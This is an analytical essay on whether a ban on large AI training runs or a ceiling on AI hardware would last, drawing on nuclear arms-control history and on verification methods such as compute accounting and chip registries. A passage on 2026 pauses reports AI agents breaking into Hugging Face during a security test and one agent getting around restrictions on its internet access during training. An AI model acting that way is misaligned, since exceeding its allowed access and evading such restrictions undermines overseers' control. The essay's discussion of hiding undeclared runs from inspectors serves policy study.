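Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a treaty can end without having failed. She examined a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than half had a fixed term, and 60% dealt with matters where unforeseen events could greatly change what each party gained.

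Her best example is the 1962 coffee agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected theirs to grow. Both could accept an agreement that would expire in a few years, and without an expiry date there might have been no agreement. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and over that time Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. An earlier paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005), found that fixed terms become more common as uncertainty and risk aversion increase, and less common as they become more burdensome to use. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* puts more weight on the existing laws and institutions around a new agreement.

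Koremenos's theory fits arsenal ceilings well. The number of warheads a government thinks it needs depends on what its rivals build, so it is reluctant to accept a permanent limit. New START's fixed term may therefore have reflected these changing needs more than it caused the treaty's end. Koremenos would also judge the series of agreements as a whole instead of each one, but the series of American and Russian ceilings has stopped too.

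### Which explanation do the cases support?

A limit's legal status explains the least about whether it held. The 150-kiloton limit held equally well before and after ratification. SALT II lasted seven years without ever entering into force, and the conventional forces treaty remained in force for almost sixteen years after Russia stopped applying it.

The number of parties does not explain the pattern much better. The testing halt has survived with at least five powers involved, while New START expired with only two. How much outsiders can gain or spoil seems to matter more. China ended the informal halt on destroying satellites, and its growing arsenal made New START less attractive to Washington. No outsider has yet done comparable damage to the testing halt.

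A technology may be hardest to stop in the middle of its development, when it is clearly useful and improving fast. The 1958 testing pause failed while nuclear designers still had much to learn, and the present halt began after they had learned most of what they needed. Lamberth and Scharre point out that states have also banned some weapons, such as blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed, before their armed forces came to depend on them.

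Much of this depends on how heavily a limit burdens the governments that accept it, which also explains why SALT II lasted so long and why it ended. Burden is the best single explanation, but it can't be tested if the only evidence that a limit had become burdensome is that a government broke it. Some cases have separate evidence. American laboratory directors have certified every year that they do not need to test, and the Japanese navy complained about its ratio for years before Japan gave notice. The conventional forces treaty is the clearest exception to this explanation, because the dispute went well beyond the treaty's limits.

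Timing and luck also played a part. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes a book in which Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control. The testing halt began as the Soviet Union was collapsing and might not have begun under other leaders. Once a halt exists, though, it continues as long as countries have no reason to test.

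### How much can ten cases show?

Three of the five limits on acts in the table are still in effect, and none of the five limits on holdings is. If the three survivors had been picked at random from the ten, all three would be limits on acts about one time in twelve. The difference looks suggestive, but it depends heavily on which cases one counts.

A state that tests nothing obeys both the testing halt and the 150-kiloton limit, so they are not really separate surviving limits. If they count as one, the chance rises to one in six. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans holding chemical weapons as well as using them, and it remains in effect despite violations by Syria and others. Adding it as a limit on holdings raises the chance to one in three. Adding the Limited Test Ban Treaty would lower the chance.

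Any list of arms limits is more likely to include famous treaties than quiet understandings, and many proposed limits never took effect, so they have no duration to measure. Arms control is rare, as Coe and Vaynman point out, so the cases here are the exceptions in which governments managed some restraint. The cases also influenced one another. Russian officials used the end of one treaty to justify leaving another, and the same few governments appear in almost every case.

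## Would a ban on large AI training runs last?

No government has banned large training runs, so there is no record of how long such a ban would last. The evidence is limited to agreements drafted by researchers and the causes that kept nuclear testing stopped. Only some of those causes would apply to AI.

### What the proposals would forbid

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would ban training runs above a stated size, and the other four deal with verification and leave the number open. The strictest of the bans is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *Toward a Global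 Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, which Koopmanschap and Barten count as a ban. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
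| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The proposed limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues, who propose the lowest, estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Their limit would therefore forbid training runs of a size that dozens of developers had already completed. Outside estimates put the largest runs of 2025 at a few times 10^26 FLOP, so a limit of 10^27 would not have forbidden any run that year.

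Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead limit the computation used in training, measured in FLOP, and set the limit low because nobody knows what size of run would be dangerous. Their definition of a training run covers the first large run, later fine-tuning and large automated searches for better settings, so a developer could not escape the limit by renaming the work. Models that exist when the agreement takes effect could receive up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. An international technical body could also exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

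The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests has been cited as a precedent for a numerical cap. The comparison is apt because a ban on training runs above a certain size is closer to that limit than to the CTBT, which bans all nuclear tests. Training itself would be lawful, and governments would argue about how much of it had taken place.

### How inspectors would check a run

Under the draft agreement, a government would report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it began and provide the code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for saved copies of the partly trained model and order a pause.

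One version of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, treats a research application as approved if reviewers don't reply within 30 days or ask for more time. In the other version, American or Chinese inspectors could block a rival's lawful research by withholding a signature. The first rule invites abuse by applicants and the second by reviewers, so neither looks stable between governments that distrust each other.

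It is harder to show that chips are not being used for an undeclared run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) outlines a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job its chips run. Inspectors rerun a sample of those jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

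Inspectors would have little margin for error. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a month if the chips averaged half their top speed. If inspectors could account for 95% of these, the remaining 6 × 10^23 or so a month would be enough to exceed a limit of 10^24 in less than two months. Exceeding a limit of 10^25 would take more than a year.

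Another method restricts the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 might exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group. They could still answer users' questions, which takes little traffic, but they could not efficiently join thousands of others in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart thought this possible with small changes to existing technology. But they judged a training limit difficult to verify overall, and most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research.

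### A visible building and an invisible run

Like a nuclear test, a training run has a beginning and an end, but it can last for weeks and gives no public signal. The table shows how long runs of different sizes would take on H100 chips at half speed.

| Size of run (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 23 days | 2 days | 6 hours |
| 10^25 | 8 months | 23 days | 2 days |
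| 10^27 | 64 years | 6 years | 8 months |

The stricter the limit, the less time inspectors have to catch a breach. A company with 100,000 chips could break the 10^24 limit within hours. A strict limit is also easier to break in secret, because about 260 chips could do a run of that size in three months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 looks much like an ordinary commercial building, and 100 fit in a shipping container. A run of 10^27 would need about 260,000 chips for three months, which would be very hard to hide.

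Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large training run a "reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, power and coordination. That is true of the data centre, but people outside cannot tell whether its chips are training a new model, serving customers or analysing intelligence. Similarly, they cannot see the warheads on a missile in a closed silo.

Daley's main argument is that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. Records that show a run stayed below a limit could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its research. A government that feared this would share less. The gaps would leave doubt about compliance, which opponents at home would use to demand more access, and those demands would increase the fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle because better analysis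 extracts more secrets from the same records, including those collected years earlier.

Daley applies this argument to an agreement weaker than a ban, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. A ban would face the same difficulty with more at stake. He proposes that the two sides design monitoring that shows whether each is complying and reveals little else, and test in advance how much it leaks. He doubts that this can be done perfectly against a determined state. He cites an encouraging but slow nuclear precedent, in which an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that the CTBT's monitoring system later used.

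A breach would also be harder to reverse. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to other states that every copy is gone. The largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A secret nuclear test would give the tester some knowledge but leave the other powers with their arsenals, whereas a secret training run would give the violator a finished model that it could run on a handful of chips. Daley points out that detecting the run afterwards provides information but no warning.

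### Substitutes that defeat the purpose

AI developers would have substitutes for large training runs, just as weapons laboratories had substitutes for test explosions. They can train an existing model further (post-training), often by rewarding it for successful answers. They can let a model compute for longer on each question, as "reasoning" models do. They can also train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation).

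Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of that model's training compute. Many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP are already public, so a developer could use them as teachers for a lawful run. The draft's limit on post-training would restrict large changes to these models, but Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using them.

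The effect of letting models compute for longer is less certain. Daley notes that it can add new abilities without a new training run. Barnett points out that if dangerous results required very large amounts of this computation, only large sites could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those sites.

Judging by the nuclear record, good substitutes should make a ban last longer because they make it easier to obey. But simulation has not allowed any state to confirm that a radically new strategic warhead would work, so the testing halt still prevents something important. Substitutes for large AI training runs make models more capable, which is what supporters of a ban want to prevent. A ban on large training runs could therefore be obeyed for a long time while achieving less every year.

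Scher and colleagues would close this gap by also restricting research into better AI methods. They think the relevant researchers number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to monitor through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. The testing halt required no such controls and left weapons laboratories free to do almost all their other work. Adding research controls would make a training ban more effective but would give the people it restricted far more reason to oppose it. Barnett adds that controls on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

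### How fast a fixed limit loses its force

Better algorithms and data reduce the computing needed to train a model to a given level. If the need falls by a factor r each year, then after t years the run that matches today's run of size C has the size:

C / r^t

If C is 10^25 FLOP and r is 3, the matching run after three years takes 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If r is 6, it takes 10^25 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

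Estimates of r vary widely. Scher and colleagues use 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. The table's last column shows when a 10^22 FLOP run, which the draft agreement would leave unmonitored, could match a 10^25 FLOP run done today.

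| Yearly factor | Size after one year | Size after three years | Years until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^22 | 3 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 1.7 |

None of these rates is well established. Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, and researchers must fit trends to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports individual estimates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, and warns that the method is quite unreliable. MIRI's figure of 60 depends on weights that its researcher chose by judgement. Developers also tune models to the tests that researchers use to measure ability, which makes progress look faster than it is.

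There is also a reason to expect slower erosion under a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes that help more as runs grow. One was the move to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, its advantage over an older design was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If growing runs produced much of the progress, a limit on their size would slow it. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI also observes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data, which developers could keep improving under a ban.

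Most of these rates also describe how little compute developers need to match a capability level that somebody has already reached. Without larger runs to copy from, developers might progress more slowly once they had caught up with the models that existed before the ban.

Even a fixed limit would slow AI progress considerably, though it would not halt it. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency also triples each year, the combined effect equals a 15-fold annual increase in computing. A ban would stop the growth in computing, but efficiency would keep improving. Counted in factors of ten, progress would continue at about 40% of its former pace, or about 60% if efficiency improves tenfold a year.

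To hold AI at a constant level, governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could do this, using capability tests to see when smaller runs had caught up with larger ones. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto approval.

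The main weakness of a training ban compared with the testing halt is that its limit would have to keep falling. Developers need only about a third as much computation each year to get the same result, so a fixed limit would lose its force if governments did nothing. The ban would therefore depend on repeated agreement between rivals, as New START did, and each reduction would forbid training runs that had been lawful the month before. The testing halt avoids this problem because a limit of zero never needs revising. The 150-kiloton limit on tests avoided it too, because the yield that weapons designers needed for the same result was not falling at that rate.

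Gradual change would at least give warning, but Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A jump of that size would make a limit obsolete at once, possibly without other governments knowing.

### Stopping in the middle of rapid progress

States had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests by the time the CTBT opened for signature, and the most experienced of them had little left to learn from another. No more than about 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers were still learning a great deal from each larger run. A ban on large training runs would be more like the 1958 testing pause, which came after fewer than 300 tests and did not last. The number of runs does not measure how much remains to be learned. But the heads of US nuclear weapons laboratories certify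 each year that they do not need to resume testing, and no head of an AI company certifies that the company does not need a larger run.

Scher and colleagues cite the early ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. But that 1995 protocol forbids using or transferring the lasers, not developing them. It is also too late for an early ban on large AI models, since companies already sell them to millions of customers.

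The nuclear testing halt preserves an American lead, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the US lead in AI. American companies could keep using their existing models, but rivals could catch up through better algorithms and distillation. Daley argues that a leader who expects a lasting advantage from winning the AI race has little reason even to warn its rival of large runs. A government that feared losing the race, or feared what the winner might build, would see more value in a ban.

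Other countries might see a training ban as a way to preserve the leading countries' advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One lesson comes from the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. States about to join a training ban would also have an incentive to complete their largest runs first, as France and China did with their last nuclear tests, and they would still have those models after the ban began.

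A training ban would also be more vulnerable to countries outside it than the testing halt has been. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they expected the next competitor to catch up within a couple of years. India's tests did not make American warheads less useful, but a more capable model from a country outside the ban could quickly make the models permitted under it obsolete. The United States and China would have to persuade or force all other countries to comply, and the draft allows measures beyond sanctions.

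Hatz reports that critics reject the comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology, largely in private hands and hard to detect, and because experts disagree about its dangers. She replies that a comparison can be useful because it shows which policies will not carry over. These differences make a ban less likely to last, but its timing matters more. A ban would be much easier to keep if large runs stopped producing better models, though by then fewer people would see a need for one.

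Public opposition could help a ban last. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. But a training run produces no fallout, and people living next to a data centre cannot tell when one begins. The nuclear protests grew after accidents and announcements, so an AI movement would probably need an incident that people could trace to a particular run in order to grow.

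### What became of the softer limits

Governments and companies have so far tried only weaker measures. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the US government any training run above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order set no limit on the size of runs. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The requirement had lasted less than 15 months. It had cost companies little, but it rested on one president's authority, so his successor could revoke it alone. California later used the same 10^26 threshold in a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

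The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has a firmer legal basis. Developers above it must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, but they may train models of any size. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the Commission can change the threshold without passing a new law. The two trends in AI would push it in opposite directions. As algorithms improve, smaller runs become as capable as those the EU first had in mind, which is a reason to lower the threshold. As budgets grow, more companies cross it, which gives them and regulators a reason to raise it.

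Company pledges have depended on what competitors do. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the promise in February 2026, after about two years and five months. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The nuclear moratoria that failed also broke down within about three years. Unlike them, Anthropic's promise was conditional and bound only one company, so it is even weaker evidence than they are about whether a ban covering everyone would last.

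Companies did pause training in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

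On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that it was unnecessary. Later that month, the Associated Press reported, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

None of these measures was a ban, because each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and no outsider could hold it to either decision. The pauses show that companies will interrupt valuable work after a frightening incident, at least for a few weeks. The companies stopped because of how their agents behaved during training and testing, and the proposed limits on FLOP would not have required them to stop.

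## Would a ceiling on AI hardware last?

Under a ceiling on AI hardware, inspectors would not need to know what each chip was computing. The ceiling would face many of the pressures that ended New START's limits on missiles and bombers. But a handful of companies make the chips and owners replace them every few years, which could help it last longer than a limit on warheads.

### What the proposals would limit

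Two of the proposals to ban the largest training runs, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, would also cap the speed of hardware. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues set the ceiling at 10^19 FLOP per second and Aguirre at 10^20. Both proposals would require a licence above a hundredth of their ceiling. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the ceilings equal roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

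The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets no ceiling on the size of a site, but it would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Chips would count as a group if they were in the same place or if their connections carried more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet lines outside data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the threshold by accident. Declared facilities could remain in private hands, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

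The draft's production rules are the closest it comes to a true ceiling. Its governing council, at first only the United States and China, could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Scher and colleagues want to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth, but not for a stockpile that a state could exploit quickly after leaving the agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest production quotas, along with a global registry of chips. Unlike New START, none of these proposals gives each country a fixed total.

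### From a stock of chips to the size of a run

The time a training run takes depends on its size and on the chips available:

time = C / (N × s × u)

A training run takes C/(N × s × u) seconds, where C is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u is the share of that speed that the run achieves. If s = 10^15 and u = 0.4, then 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Sixteen chips would need about 50 years for the same run.

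| Limit | Speed (FLOP per second) | H100s | Time for a 10^25 run | Largest run in a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, inspection above | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 50 years | 2 × 10^23 |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence above | 10^17 | 100 | 8 years | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Aguirre, licence above | 10^18 | 1,000 | 10 months | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Miotti and colleagues, ceiling | 10^19 | 10,000 | 29 days | 1.3 × 10^26 |
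| Aguirre, ceiling | 10^20 | 100,000 | 3 days | 1.3 × 10^27 |

By these figures, a training run of 10^24 operations would take five years on 16 chips. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume that chips reach half their top speed and use lower-precision numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast.

The last column gives the size of run that each ceiling rules out even if nobody monitors what the chips do. A run at the 10^27 FLOP limit proposed by Miotti and colleagues would take about eight years at a site that keeps to their hardware ceiling, whatever software the operator used and whatever it told inspectors. Aguirre would ban runs of the same size, but a site at his ceiling could finish one in under ten months, so his proposal would still need inspectors to check what large sites were computing.

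A ceiling also makes a breach slower. A company with 100,000 chips could break a strict ban on training runs within hours, but a company held to 10,000 would first have to obtain another 90,000, install them and find the electricity to run them.

This works only if operators cannot combine sites. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each, perfectly linked, could finish a 10^27 run in about ten months. Training over long distances is less efficient, but researchers are improving it. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into training methods that could work outside monitored facilities.

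Limiting a country's total would do much less than limiting its sites. Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million AI chips to China. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and could work together, they could complete a 10^27 run in 26 days. Making such a run take five years would require a national ceiling of about 16,000 chips, or 1.4% of what China has. No government with an AI industry would accept that. A realistic national ceiling would restrict how many large runs a country could do and how many customers it could serve, but it would not prevent any particular run.

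### Counting chips

New START counted warheads regardless of their power. A limit on the number of chips would be easier to evade, because newer chips are much faster. The proposals therefore count speed. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

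Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that memory and the connections between chips, as well as speed, determine how well a cluster trains models. Nvidia's H200 has the same top speed as the H100 but about three-quarters more memory. Scher and colleagues therefore limit memory as well, and under their rule an owner could keep sixteen H100s but only nine H200s outside declared facilities. Each refinement makes the count fairer and adds a definition that parties can dispute, as New START's rules on bombers did.

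The draft would give governments 120 days to find all their larger clusters and submit a register with locations, types and serial numbers. They would then update it at least every 90 days. Owners would announce each transfer 14 days ahead, and inspectors could watch it. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so nobody could pass off a working chip as scrap.

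The hard part is the first inventory of chips. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s would draw about a gigawatt, so nobody could hide them all in one place. But they would be much less conspicuous if spread over a hundred sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide a site with 10,000 chips or more.

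A ceiling can tolerate some error, though. A thousand hidden H100s would need 79 years for a training run of 10^27 operations, but only about ten months for one of 10^25. A small undercount would therefore be acceptable if only the larger runs were dangerous, but not if the smaller ones were too. As algorithms improve, smaller runs may become dangerous, so a margin of error that is acceptable today may not be in five years.

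Smuggling would make the count less reliable over time. Warheads have no commercial market, but AI chips are small, valuable and legal to own in most places. Outside estimates of the number smuggled into China in 2024 range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Even the low estimate is enough to fill one site at Miotti and colleagues' ceiling. A registry that followed each chip from the factory would make smuggling harder, and sellers would have to explain missing chips. It would not cover chips that left the factory before the registry began.

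### Chips outside the ceiling

Chips not covered by a hardware ceiling would strain it, as arsenals not covered by New START strained that treaty. Negotiators would also have to decide which country each chip counts against. A missile in a Russian silo is Russian, but an American company may own a chip in Malaysia and rent it to a customer in China, and a treaty could count that chip against any of the three countries.

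In October 2023 the United States extended its export ban to chips sent to third countries for companies headquartered in China, but the rule did not clearly cover renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies took advantage of the uncertainty by buying computing time from data centres in these countries, and some of the chips probably went on to China. A ceiling on chips located in China would not have counted the rented ones.

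Scher and colleagues propose making each government responsible for the chips on its territory. Parties could sell chips to one another but would not normally sell to outsiders. They could sell chip-making equipment only if the whole governing council agreed, because a country might join, build factories with imported equipment and then leave. These rules would require the cooperation of every country with a large data centre.

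China's chip industry is a bigger problem. It is much smaller than the one that supplies Nvidia, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it already produces some notable AI chips. A treaty that included China would need inspectors in Chinese factories, some of which may also make chips for the armed forces. If China stayed out, the treaty would restrain its members but not the country that the United States worries about most.

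### Equal or proportional shares

Governments would also have to decide how many chips each country may have. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China, about 5.5% of the world total, and American companies own most of the rest. A freeze at current levels would preserve an even larger gap than a freeze on warheads would. An equal limit would either allow China a huge build-up or make American companies scrap or sell chips they have already paid for.

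China could see a freeze as an attempt to lock in an American lead, as the Soviet Union saw the 1946 American plan for atomic energy. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will find a similar basis for an AI agreement until those powers have a shared idea of what a stable balance would look like.

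A ceiling per site avoids part of this argument because it applies equally to every country and doesn't limit national totals, much as Lewis's pledge of 700 missiles and bombers doesn't limit warheads. The United States could still have many more sites than China, so China would gain little beyond a limit on the largest single training run. Countries with few chips might prefer a ceiling per site to national shares, since it would not hold their totals near zero.

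### A price that rises every year

Warheads have no civilian use, so no company lost customers because of New START. People use AI chips to answer customers' questions, write software and run scientific models. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. At that price, the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted would cost about $630 billion, excluding buildings, networks and power. This is only a rough guide to their value, because the chips differ in age and price. A site at Miotti and colleagues' ceiling would have about $310 million worth of chips, and the largest data centres already have many times more.

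Chip sellers would lose too. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China alone, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). These products were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200 and is two generations behind Nvidia's best.

New START became more burdensome to the United States as China's arsenal grew. A hardware ceiling would become more burdensome even if rivals did nothing, because more people would want to use AI. Each year, the gap between the chips customers wanted to buy and the chips the ceiling allowed would widen, making it more profitable to raise the ceiling. Naval limits in the 1920s did not face this pressure because battleships had no private customers.

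Treaty drafters can reduce this burden. They could allow any number of chips as long as slow connections kept them from training large models together, and Scher and colleagues would let declared sites keep running existing models. But a state that left the treaty could reconnect the chips it had kept for customers and use them for a forbidden training run, much as the United States still had stored warheads available when New START expired. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they do not think the extra warning time clearly justifies scrapping them.

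The proposed limits would also restrict research into faster chips and better ways of making them. This would stop owners from getting more computing power from the same number of chips. But it would also threaten the business that Nvidia and its suppliers depend on, so the limits would have wealthier opponents than most arms treaties have had.

### Why chips may be easier to limit than warheads

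Almost all advanced AI chips depend on the same few suppliers, whereas each major nuclear power can build warheads in its own closed plants. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, mostly for AI chips at two or three plants. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they left the chip plants, as INF Treaty inspectors watched missiles leave a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today.

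This concentration also gives a few places great power over a treaty. China claims Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, and Taiwan could not simply sign as a state. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A war over Taiwan would destroy such an arrangement and probably much of the chip supply.

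Satellites can usually find large data centres, and there are few enough for inspectors to handle. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite put the number above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. That was probably an undercount, and most of those sites were not built for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Covering smaller sites would be a much larger task, since there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts.

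Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the search for hidden data centres and scattered chips from the task of checking what declared chips do. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies could help with the search now, but the devices needed to check declared chips still require a lot of research. A hardware ceiling would therefore rely more on existing methods than a ban on training runs would. It would also expose fewer secrets, because inspectors could count chips without seeing code or data. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties would shrink to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. That conclusion is less reassuring about small clusters, because the paper mainly considered AI development on thousands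 of chips.

Chips also go out of use much sooner than warheads, whose plutonium may last a century. If factories make P chips a year and each chip serves for L years, the world's stock settles at P × L. Factories making four million chips a year, each with a life of five years, would sustain a stock of 20 million. If governments cut production to two million a year, the stock would fall to ten million over five years without anyone finding and destroying chips. Hidden chips would wear out too, and their owners could not easily replace them.

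The calculation is probably too optimistic. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years but give no data. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. If production fell, they would keep old chips longer. If chips lasted eight years, making two million a year would sustain a stock of 16 million.

Production control could still allow a ceiling to continue when governments do nothing, as the testing halt does, unlike New START. That depends on how the treaty is written. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council may set production limits only if both the United States and China agree, so there would be no limit if they disagreed. If the treaty instead kept the previous year's quota until both agreed to change it, the ceiling would stay in place during a disagreement.

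### The American caps of 2025

The closest any government has come to a hardware ceiling was a US export rule issued in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three tiers. About 18 close allies could import AI chips without a cap, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could import almost none. Most other countries each had a basic cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A separate programme let approved data-centre operators import more.

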